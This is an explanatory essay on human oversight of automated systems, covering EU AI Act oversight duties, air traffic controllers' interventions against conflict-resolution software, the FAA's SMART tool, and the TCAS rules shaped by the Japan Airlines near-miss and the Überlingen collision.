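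### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those used in education, asylum decisions and criminal justice, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

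Article 14 describes what overseers should be able to do, but it places the duty on the maker. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article makes an overseer personally liable for a missed intervention, though an employer or a court might later ask why an overseer who could have stopped the system did not.

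These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 14 applies only indirectly to aircraft and air traffic equipment covered by EU aviation safety law, through the Commission's duty to take the article's requirements into account when writing aviation rules.

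Article 14 also requires makers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object to placing the duty on makers, or at least on makers alone. A maker controls the screen's design, but the organisation using the system controls much of the setting in which people come to over-rely on it.

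Awareness may not help much either. The students in Skitka's experiment knew their aid could fail, but they still missed far more of the events it did not announce than students without an aid did. The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove an overseer was biased, someone would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and many decisions about asylum or education have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

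### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or proposed laws, that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some allow an algorithm to advise as long as a person makes the decision. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

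Green argues that the evidence does not support these policies, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can buy the algorithm, assign an employee to check it, and blame that employee for its errors, so the law has in effect created a moral crumple zone.

Supporters of oversight rules accept part of this criticism. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it called human oversight "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights, but presented it as one safeguard among several. The European Parliament had already warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and that keeping a human involved will not always work. It proposed combining oversight with safer design and appropriate training. Supporters can also point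 out that an algorithm applies fixed rules, whereas a person can recognise an unusual case that its designers did not foresee. Removing the person to avoid creating a scapegoat would also remove the chance of catching such cases.

This reply is strong when the overseer has time, relevant information and real authority, as many pilots do, but weak when an official must approve hundreds of recommendations a day and explain every refusal. Article 26 addresses this difference by requiring training, authority and support, but an organisation could provide all three and still give its overseers an impossible workload.

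Green would keep human judgement and allow some government algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. The agency would therefore bear the first burden of proof, before anyone is harmed. Under a similar rule for test cars, Uber would have had to show that one person could stay alert alone at the wheel before it removed the second operator.

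## When do air traffic controllers step in?

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed giving pilots more freedom to choose their routes and more responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when pilots could not resolve a conflict themselves, when the airspace became too busy, or when safety required it. The planners hoped the airspace could then hold more traffic without more controllers.

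Dekker and Woods trace this role to management by exception, a principle from factory management. In 1911, the engineer Frederick Taylor advised that managers should see only short summaries in which an assistant had already marked anything unusually good or bad. In the 1970s, engineers applied the principle to automated systems, with a computer as the assistant. An exception manager leaves the work to other people or machines and intervenes only when they are not coping.

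### The silent aircraft

The system did not exist in 1999, so nobody could observe controllers doing this job. Dekker and Woods instead worked with pilots, controllers and airline safety officers to devise what they call future incidents, which are problems that could occur in any air traffic system, such as a thunderstorm, a loss of cabin pressure or a radio failure. They then asked other practitioners to solve these problems under the proposed rules.

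In the incident they describe most fully, the participants were four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows flights for an airline. The group studied mock pages from a future controllers' handbook, then gathered around a picture of a radar display showing two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had just reported starting to climb when its radio failed and it stopped reporting its altitude. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but it could have reached 37,000 by then. The group could not agree whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or carry on to its home base. A rush-hour wave of aircraft was approaching, and the controllers were not directing any of them.

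The controllers considered several ways to intervene, each less forceful than the one before, and found an objection to all of them.

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart | A "mad scramble" for the controller, and possibly twice the spacing needed |
| Ask every pilot to announce a manoeuvre before making it | Too many messages for a controller who is already busy |
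| Take control of only the aircraft at the front | The aircraft behind could do anything, and the controller might steer two together |
| Warn incoming pilots about the silent aircraft | Nobody knew what it was going to do |

Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything, since they had so little information. Another suggested that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays. This was a poor reason not to intervene, because those displays can't show an aircraft's height without its altitude reports, which this aircraft had stopped sending.

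Dekker and Woods conclude that an exception manager is in a double bind. An early intervention has to cover many aircraft, because it is not yet clear which ones the problem will affect. It creates a lot of work, delays traffic and is hard to justify to pilots who see nothing wrong. A controller who waits learns which aircraft are in danger, but then has very little time to give them detailed instructions, while the aircraft around them still choose their own paths. Dekker and Woods think that training and experience would help only slightly.

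An alarm does not remove the dilemma either, because whoever sets it decides when the controller should become involved. An early alarm will flag many problems that would have resolved themselves, while a late one means the controller takes over when the situation is already getting worse.

The group's failure to agree is weak evidence that a controller would do nothing in a real emergency. The participants had no time limit, and the researchers wanted them to explore as many possibilities as possible, which encourages objections. A controller working alone with two minutes left would have to choose something. The argument about timing is more convincing than the group's discussion, and Dekker and Woods report that their other incidents involved the same trade-offs. But the seriousness of the dilemma depends on how much disruption acting early would cause. An aircraft with an unknown height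 and destination is close to the worst case, because it could threaten almost anyone. When only two aircraft are involved and a small turn would separate them, intervening early causes little disruption.

### Blocking the software

The NASA simulation described earlier gave controllers a similar choice, but with moving traffic and a time limit. Hunt and colleagues analysed the work of five controllers, all current or recently retired front-line managers at US control centres. Each controlled one sector of high-altitude airspace around Cleveland. After a day of training, they worked six 40-minute runs in one day.

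The software usually resolved conflicts early, without the controller's approval. It passed a conflict to the controller if it could not find a solution within set limits, such as a turn of no more than 60 degrees or a delay of no more than 90 seconds. As a last resort, it sent the aircraft a turn with two minutes left. Controllers could block this turn, but the command also stopped all the software's other messages to the aircraft, including routine ones such as a change of radio frequency. The block lasted until the controllers removed it, so they had to keep watching that aircraft themselves.

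Two of the controllers together blocked the software in 40 conflicts, three times at the experimenters' suggestion. The other three together blocked it in 11, four times at the experimenters' suggestion. Excluding the prompted cases, the first two each blocked it about once every 13 minutes, and the other three each did so about once every 100 minutes.

The frequent users usually blocked the software for one of two reasons. In 19 of the 40 conflicts, they judged that the alert was false and waited for it to disappear. In 16, they changed an aircraft's altitude. Most of the false alerts involved one aircraft in level flight and another climbing or descending, whose path is harder to predict.

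They tended to step in fairly late, but usually before the software displayed its last-minute turn, which it did with three minutes left.

| Time left before the predicted loss of separation | Conflicts in which the two frequent users blocked the software |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes or more | 8 |
| Between 3 and 7 minutes | 20 |
| Between 2 and 3 minutes | 9 |
| Less than 2 minutes | 3 |

About 66 per cent of the conflicts the controllers blocked had six minutes or less to run, compared with 42 per cent of those they did not block. Hunt and colleagues suggest that false alerts may be easier to recognise as the aircraft get closer. The controllers may also have worried that if the software failed late, they would have no time for a backup plan. Both explanations fit Dekker and Woods's account of waiting for evidence while time runs out, except that these controllers usually found a moment when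 they had enough evidence and enough time.

### Why did they block it?

The controllers' comments suggest they often wanted to prevent a turn. One did not want the software to turn an aircraft that was still climbing ten minutes away. Another had already fixed a conflict, but the alert came back because the pilot was still carrying out the instruction. The controller blocked the software to keep it from sending a different instruction.

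*A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) compared how the software and the controllers resolved conflicts in the same experiment. The software rarely changed an aircraft's altitude, and its last-minute system could only order turns. The controllers used altitude changes in roughly a quarter or more of the common types of conflict. They also began to act sooner after an alert, partly because the software's settings stopped it from acting more than eight minutes before a predicted loss of separation. Controllers may therefore have blocked the software in some cases because they preferred a different solution, not because they believed it would fail.

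Boredom was another motive. One frequent user said, "Since I'm not doing anything, let me NU those", referring to the blocking command. The other said "Oh, got something to do!" when a new conflict appeared, and then blocked the software. Both conflicts had more than three minutes left. Hunt and colleagues see some value in this, because blocking the software let bored controllers become involved again. But boredom is a poor reason to override a working system, because every block gives the controller another aircraft to watch, and the controller may later be too busy to watch it.

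The experiment's rules on responsibility gave controllers who cared only about blame a reason to leave the software alone. Controllers shared responsibility with the software for losses of separation, but they were not liable if it failed to detect a conflict, alert them or send a last-minute turn. This exemption would presumably not cover a controller who had stopped the software from sending the turn. Two of the five controllers still intervened often, but they faced no legal or career risk in a simulation.

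The results show both readiness and reluctance to intervene, but they come from only five people on one day. The difference between the frequent users and the others could reflect their personalities or sectors. The three who rarely used the command may have been reluctant, but they may also have been satisfied with the software or still unfamiliar with a new tool.

The interventions are also hard to evaluate. The three less frequent users correctly recognised the false alerts that they blocked and waited out, since none of these conflicts ended in a loss of separation. But Hunt and colleagues do not report how many false alerts the controllers failed to recognise, and those would have led to needless turns. The altitude changes are even harder to judge, because nobody replayed the same traffic to see whether the software's solution would have been worse.

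The controllers in these cases were responding to an alert, so the simulation also does not show that controllers would catch a conflict the software had missed. In earlier experiments, controllers who only watched traffic were poor at detecting conflicts themselves.

### Rejecting their own solutions

Controllers sometimes reject a machine's advice even when it copies what they did earlier. In a European project called MUFASA, 16 controllers solved conflicts in a simulator. They later saw the same conflicts in disguise, with advice they believed came from software. Some of this advice replayed their own solutions. They accepted these replays more often than other advice and responded to them faster, but still rejected about 25 per cent.

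Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested three explanations. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently on different days, distrust advice from a machine, or have a display that doesn't help them understand the advice. Fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, solved one conflict by hand four times, with other traffic scenarios in between so that they would not recognise it. Two weeks later, they solved it again with advice based on either their own style or a colleague's.

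How consistent the controllers were depends on what counts as the same solution. Only six turned the same aircraft every time. But 11 were consistent in where they sent the aircraft they turned: seven always sent it behind the other aircraft and four always sent it in front. The remaining three sent it behind twice and in front twice.

A fairly small amount of inconsistency could produce a 25 per cent rejection rate. Suppose a controller has two ways to solve a conflict and uses the favourite 85 per cent of the time. The solutions on two different days will match with a probability of 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.75, so about a quarter of the replays will differ from what the controller would choose now. This calculation assumes that controllers reject every solution except the one they prefer at that moment, but the trainees in the follow-up accepted 12 of 18 pieces of advice in a colleague's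 style, compared with 14 of 18 in their own. Inconsistency is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from software, although the solutions were identical. The controllers rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own. But they accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so the experiment could not show whether the source affected their decisions. The display made no difference to how often the trainees accepted advice, although they found one version easier to understand.

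At least two people said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, but this may not show reluctance to intervene. The researchers had told everyone that the advice would always solve the conflict, even if it was not the best solution, so accepting it was safe and saved the effort of working out an alternative. Controllers would not have this guarantee at work, where habitually agreeing could lead them to follow a bad instruction.

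Omission bias cannot explain these choices, because the controllers had to click a button either to accept or to reject the advice. The experiments measured how willing controllers were to contradict a machine, but not to interrupt one that was already acting.

### Advice from machine learning

MAHALO, a later European project, tested advice from machine-learning models, which learn from data instead of only following programmed rules. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine tasks, detected conflicts and suggested a turn for one aircraft.

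The researchers compared three types of advice. Personal advice matched the individual controller's habits, group advice matched the habits of the controllers as a group, and optimised advice ignored habits and aimed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation as possible. Each controller had provided too little data to train a reliable machine-learning model, so the researchers built the personal advice themselves from patterns in the controller's earlier solutions.

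Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the turn by a few degrees or make a larger change. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft instead. The table shows how far the separation in the controllers' final solutions differed from the distance the advice aimed for, in one of the two conflicts used in each country.

| Trial | Optimised advice | Personal advice | Group advice |
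|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.54 nautical miles | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| Sweden | 2.02 | 0.70 | 1.45 |

Of the three types of advice, controllers in Italy changed the optimised advice least, while those in Sweden changed it most. For the Swedish conflict in the table, the differences between individual types of advice were not statistically significant, but in the other Swedish conflict, controllers changed the optimised advice significantly more than either alternative.

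The likely reason is that "optimised" meant different things in the two trials. The Italian version kept the aircraft about seven nautical miles apart at their closest point, and the Swedish version more than ten, twice the usual minimum. The Swedish controllers apparently thought this was more than they needed. The Italian version also gave its advice much earlier, so the distance may not be the only reason.

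Westin and colleagues conclude that controllers find personalised advice more acceptable. The Italian results do not support this as a general claim, because controllers there preferred advice that ignored their habits to advice built from them. There is better evidence that controllers respond well to advice that keeps aircraft about as far apart as they would themselves.

The researchers also varied how much the software explained its advice. Some advice showed only the suggested turn, some added a diagram of the safe and unsafe headings, and some added a written explanation that included the planned separation distance. More explanation did not increase acceptance overall, and it sometimes reduced agreement. Controllers could see that the suggested turn would leave more or less space than they would have left themselves. Lower agreement is not necessarily a failure, since a good explanation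 should help a controller recognise bad advice as well as accept good advice.

The option to adjust a turn by a few degrees also addresses Dekker and Woods's complaint that an alarm often leaves a controller with only two choices, to let the automation continue or to take over completely. An adjustment lets the controller correct one part of a plan and keep the rest. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) draw design guidelines from the MAHALO trials. They argue that this freedom is worth having even when controllers make an optimal solution slightly worse, and that people with final responsibility for safety also need the authority to change what the system does.

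### Disagreement and self-protection

Controllers say they are quite willing to contradict AI. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries. They asked them to imagine a busy sector in which AI had detected a conflict and suggested turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. All eight said they would accept the advice if they agreed with it. If they thought a simple turn would be enough, more said they would reject the advice than accept it. Their reasons included trust in their own skills and the time needed to transmit the longer instruction.

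The experienced Swedish controllers, by contrast, accepted nearly all the advice. They knew it would work, whereas the people interviewed had no such assurance. Interviewees may also overestimate how often they would disagree with a machine during a busy shift.

All eight controllers wanted an explanation from the AI when they had to write a report on their actions, and seven wanted one when they had to justify a decision to a supervisor. Two suggested that the AI could write the report in a way that protected them. Yet the controllers ranked reporting and justification among the least important uses of an explanation, well below checking that the advice was safe. The interviews suggest that controllers think about having to defend their decisions, but not that this makes them follow the AI's advice.

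### What AI does in air traffic control in 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an AI system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) in 2026. It has a much smaller role than the software in NASA's simulation. According to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the agency awarded an $875 million contract to Air Space Intelligence, whose technology already helped airline dispatchers. Sceptics questioned whether the technology would work for the whole country.

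SMART began operating in the Washington area in September. Many experts were sceptical of how the FAA was introducing it (Klawans, 2026, *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*), and some members of Congress asked for a pause (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). One critic, Representative Don Beyer, said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). By mid-November, the system covered the airspace of all 22 US en route centres, which control aircraft between airports (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

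The system's main users are traffic managers, who try to prevent too many flights from arriving in the same place at once. The FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control* describes a platform that combines 200 streams of data to recommend changes to schedules and the use of airspace. The magazine *Flying* calls it a strategic planning tool and notes that human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In *Duffy*, Ryan (2026) reports that Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, has promised to introduce AI into air traffic control gradually and under human oversight.

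People therefore keep the authority to decide, and SMART's recommendations have no effect until somebody acts on them. NASA's simulated software, by contrast, went ahead unless a controller blocked it, and TCAS's instructions to pilots take priority over a controller's. The main danger with SMART is that busy staff might approve a poor recommendation out of habit, not that they might fail to stop it in time.

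SMART could make early intervention easier to justify. AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* quotes Duffy as saying that a controller could change a flight path slightly and prevent a conflict up to two hours in advance, instead of seeing it 15 minutes ahead. A prediction that early can't be precise. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 960 nautical miles in two hours, so a 1 per cent error in its predicted speed would put it almost ten miles from its expected position, about twice the usual horizontal separation. Many warnings would be false alarms, but a slight change of route would be much less disruptive than taking control of a wave of aircraft. Whether the early changes were worthwhile would depend on how many the software recommended and how often one created a new problem elsewhere.

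Researchers are also planning automated systems that would direct aircraft. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes a concept for the European control centre at Maastricht, which manages high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Software would take over simple flights and leave the more difficult ones to a controller. The controller would remain responsible for every flight and could take back any flight from the software.

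In an earlier simulation of this arrangement, six controllers chose which flights to hand over to the software. They seemed to pay less attention to those flights afterwards, which could make it harder to deal with a conflict between one of them and a flight the controller was still directing. De Rooij and colleagues consider several ways to handle such conflicts. The controller could resolve them alone, or the software could steer its own flight around the other one. The software could also propose moving the controller's flight, but they would require the controller to approve the move first.

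Under the Maastricht concept, the controller's responsibility would not shrink as automation increased, although IFATCA thinks it should. The controller would keep the formal power to take back any flight, but would need to know what that flight was doing to use the power well.

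## Should pilots ever overrule a collision-avoidance system?

Pilots can physically overrule TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board their aircraft, but international rules require them to follow its resolution advisories (RAs) unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This applies even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite. The rules took this form in 2003, after two encounters in which one crew obeyed TCAS and the other did not.

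### How TCAS works

TCAS relies on transponders, radios that automatically answer ground radar signals with an aircraft's identity and height. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the Überlingen collision, explains that the TCAS computer sends out its own signals and receives replies from aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead. It uses these replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction, height and closing speed, and then the time until the two aircraft are closest together.

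Above 20,000 feet, the crew receives a traffic advisory when this time falls below 48 seconds. The pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready to act, but not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise to steer by. At 35 seconds they receive an RA, such as an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. They should respond within five seconds, without waiting for a controller's permission.

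If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their resolution advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. They keep checking whether the manoeuvre is working. If it is not, they can call for a faster climb or descent of 2,500 feet per minute, or reverse the direction.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, 35 seconds from their closest approach. Each crew takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, so a crew that follows the system's instruction climbs or descends about 700 feet before the aircraft pass.

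| What the crews do | Vertical distance when they pass |
|---|---|
| Both follow their RAs | About 1,400 feet |
| One follows its RA and the other stays level | About 700 feet |
| One follows its RA and the other does the opposite | None |

When one crew does the opposite of its resolution advisory (RA) and the other crew follows its own, both aircraft climb or both descend, and they can lose the vertical separation that would have kept them apart. If the obedient crew had stayed level, the aircraft would have passed 700 feet apart. A pilot who disobeys TCAS therefore endangers both aircraft, even if the manoeuvre would have been sensible against an aircraft without TCAS.

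### Two Japan Airlines jets

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was flying from Tokyo to Naha with 427 people on board, and a DC-10 of the same airline was flying from Pusan, South Korea, to Tokyo. According to the press report *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss*, a trainee controller gave the 747 an instruction to descend that was meant for another aircraft. The trainee's instructor missed the mistake.

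TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. Fullbrook (2002) reports that the DC-10's crew obeyed, while the 747 continued the descent that the controller had ordered. Both aircraft were now descending towards the same point.

According to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*, the 747's captain thought the engines lacked the thrust to climb and feared a stall. The captain saw the DC-10 at the same height, pushed the nose down further and passed just beneath it. The captain estimated the gap at about ten metres, while investigators put it at 20 to 60 metres. The manoeuvre caused 100 injuries on the 747, according to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*.

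Current guidance does not let pilots reject a climb because they expect a stall, although the concern is legitimate. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a safety study by the European air traffic organisation, explains that even a crew at the aircraft's maximum altitude should try to climb by giving up speed to gain height. Only an actual stall warning takes priority over the RA.

The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) describes a June 2001 interim report in which investigators blamed confused communication and manoeuvres that contradicted TCAS. They recommended a study of how pilots react to TCAS warnings. Their final report asked for international rules giving TCAS priority over the controller, but it came out in July 2002, less than two weeks after the Überlingen collision.

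### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev was flying west to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed near Lake Constance. The only controller at work in Zurich was moving between two screens ten feet apart to handle a late arrival at another airport. FAA gives the following sequence:

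| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews received a traffic advisory. |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot and descended. |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev, and its crew acknowledged it four seconds later. |
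| 22 | TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 19 | The controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right. It was on their left. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a TCAS descent, but the controller was busy at the other screen. |
| 8 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. |

A copilot with no assigned duties on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and one of the pilots in charge replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The copilot repeated the point five seconds before the collision.

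The controller did not know there was a contradiction, because TCAS issued its RAs seven seconds after the first instruction to descend and controllers' screens did not show them. Maintenance had disabled the visual alarm for conflicts and the main telephone line, and a programming error in the backup line blocked calls from other centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and called Zurich three times without success. By the time the Boeing's crew reported its descent, the Zurich controller had reason to believe that moving the Tupolev had solved the problem.

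TCAS did not reverse either RA, although the Tupolev was plainly not climbing. A possible reason is that the version then in use, as EUROCONTROL describes it, could not reverse an RA while two aircraft moving in the same vertical direction remained within 100 feet of each other's height. A later version, 7.1, detects when one crew is not responding and reverses the RA given to the crew that is. It does so only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first RA and at least four remain, so it cannot prevent a collision in every case where a crew disobeys an RA.

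### Which instruction came first?

German investigators concluded that both crews had followed their own training. The Boeing's manual clearly told pilots to follow an RA. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, and Flight International reports that Russian regulations did the same. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control but also stressed the need to follow TCAS instructions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* explains that ambiguous international regulations had led national authorities and manufacturers to different interpretations.

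A rule that put the controller ahead of TCAS would have failed at Überlingen even if both crews had followed it. The controller had given an instruction only to the Tupolev, so the Boeing's crew would still have followed their RA and descended. TCAS can give both crews coordinated instructions at once, while a controller has to speak to them one at a time and may reach only one.

Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) records that in October 2002 the German investigators recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicted it. They later recommended that controllers' displays show TCAS resolution advisories. According to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, accepted the Japanese and German recommendations to give TCAS priority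 over controllers and changed its rules in November 2003.

Pilots may still depart from an RA if following it would endanger the aircraft. EUROCONTROL lists stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings as taking priority over an RA. Even then, pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA. The calculation above supports this distinction, because a crew that stays level still leaves the other crew room to escape, while a crew that manoeuvres against its RA may not.

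ICAO's rules do not let pilots disregard a resolution advisory because they can see the other aircraft. The United States allows this only if the crew has definitely identified the other aircraft and can keep safely clear of it. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, found that pilots might read some aircraft manuals as giving similar permission, although European rules do not.

Under ICAO's procedures, a controller must also not try to change an aircraft's path after its pilot reports an RA, until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Once an aircraft leaves its cleared path to follow an RA, or its pilot reports one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from any aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the crew has returned to its original clearance, or after the crew accepts a new one.

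Most people who supervise automation have to decide whom to obey and learn only afterwards whether they will be blamed, but collision-avoidance rules settle both matters in advance. A pilot who leaves an assigned altitude to follow a resolution advisory (RA) need not fear punishment for disobeying the controller, and the controller need not keep giving instructions to avoid looking negligent. After the near-collision in Japan, which happened before these rules existed, police filed accusations against a Japan Airlines pilot and both controllers.

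In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a penalty for every departure from a machine's advice can make people ignore what they know. This danger is much smaller with TCAS, because pilots usually don't know the most important thing, which is what the other crew is about to do. The exceptions to following TCAS cover most of what a pilot might know that the computer might not, such as that the aircraft is close to a stall.

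The rules work less well when the controller does not know about the RA. In June 2011, a controller's mistake put a business jet and an Airbus A319 on conflicting paths over Switzerland. The business jet's crew began to follow an RA to climb. Nine seconds later, a controller told them to descend, and they did, although international rules had given TCAS priority for more than seven years. They read back two instructions that contradicted the RA without mentioning the RA. The controller eventually realised what was happening and told them to follow TCAS, but the aircraft still passed 0.6 nautical miles apart with 50 feet of vertical separation. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, both pilots were experienced managers at their company, and investigators could not explain why they had followed the controller.

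### How often do pilots follow TCAS?

*Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) gives the best-known figures on how often pilots follow resolution advisories (RAs). It used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Pilots correctly followed 38 per cent of the RAs assessed and flew in the opposite direction in response to 34 per cent. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, called the trend alarming.

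The finding that a third of crews did the opposite of what TCAS told them depends heavily on how the study defined "opposite". If it were literally true, the system would be close to useless. The study used each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA, regardless of whether it had been climbing or descending before. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS instructs it to climb. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and then pulls up at the expected rate will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute at eight seconds, so the study would count this correct response as opposite.

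*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), the latest edition of the full report, adds a second method that allows for this. It gives pilots five seconds to react and compares the aircraft's vertical speed with what it could have reached by then. It counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction. The table shows the percentage of RAs in each category. The 12-second columns cover only RAs that lasted that long.

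| Response | Original method, 8 seconds | Original method, 12 seconds | Second method, 8 seconds | Second method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38 | 55 | 55 | 54 |
| Too weak | 24 | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| No response | Not separate | Not separate | 9 | 6 |
| Opposite | 34 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive | 4 | 11 | 4 | 11 |

Under the second method, the share of opposite responses falls from 34 per cent to 1 per cent. Michalski and Drozdowski think the original method may count too many opposite responses, but want recordings from the aircraft to settle the matter. The second method also has a weakness, because it would count a crew that held a steady descent despite an RA to climb as not responding, although its path could be as dangerous as the Tupolev's.

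Other sources also suggest that opposite responses are rare. EUROCONTROL cites data from 2011 in which 35 per cent of responses were wrong in some way but only 3 per cent were in the opposite direction. In its own online survey, 3,800 pilots reported at least 2,048 RAs over the previous five years, of which they had not properly followed about 11 per cent. Of the 139 pilots who described what they had done instead, eight had flown in the opposite direction, which would be less than 1 per cent of all the RAs.

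The survey's 11 per cent is much lower than the roughly 45 per cent that the radar study found by either method at 12 seconds. Some pilots may not have wanted to admit breaking a rule, and the respondents may not have been typical. But the radar study also counted slow, weak and excessive responses, which a pilot could easily remember as following the RA. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes an experiment that shows how much the result depends on the measure. On average, pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of the time an RA lasted, but they complied fully in only 68 per cent of the runs.

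Summaries of the radar study also differ for more ordinary reasons. FlightGlobal reports 1,184 RAs, with 33 per cent flown in the opposite direction, because it used the first edition. The researchers later removed duplicates, leaving 1,176. They could not assess 144 of these because the radar messages omitted the vertical speed limits, so the percentages cover the remaining 1,032.

Pilots complied least often with RAs to climb or descend. By the second method, they followed only about three in ten climb RAs and a third of descend RAs within eight seconds. They complied more often with RAs to level off, which made up about two thirds of the total. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that height. Often both crews are following their clearances and the aircraft would have stayed apart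 anyway.

The study offers only limited evidence on how much danger poor responses caused. In close encounters, the average vertical separation for aircraft told to descend was 407 feet when the crew followed the RA (four cases), 295 feet when the response was too weak (12 cases) and 60 feet when it was opposite by the original method (two cases). This pattern is expected from the design of TCAS, but the sample is too small to show how many collisions better compliance would prevent.

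More recent data mostly concern how often RAs happen. *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page from the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, notes that RAs have been reported more often in Switzerland since 2022. *SIRM Insights* (2025) describes an analysis by IATA, the airlines' trade association, of flights between April 2022 and March 2024, but relatively few airlines had contributed data. IATA planned to add the second method in 2025 to the system airlines use to compare their safety data, which should eventually produce better figures because airlines' own recordings are more precise than radar.

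### Why pilots depart from an RA

In EUROCONTROL's survey, 131 pilots gave a reason for not following an RA. The most common reason, given by 59 pilots, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Another 20 said the RA had ended before they could respond, and 14 said they were too close to the ground. Only six distrusted TCAS, and five had received a contradictory instruction from a controller. EUROCONTROL considers that not following the RA may have been legitimate in about 38 per cent of cases, mostly because the RA was too short or the aircraft was too close to the ground.

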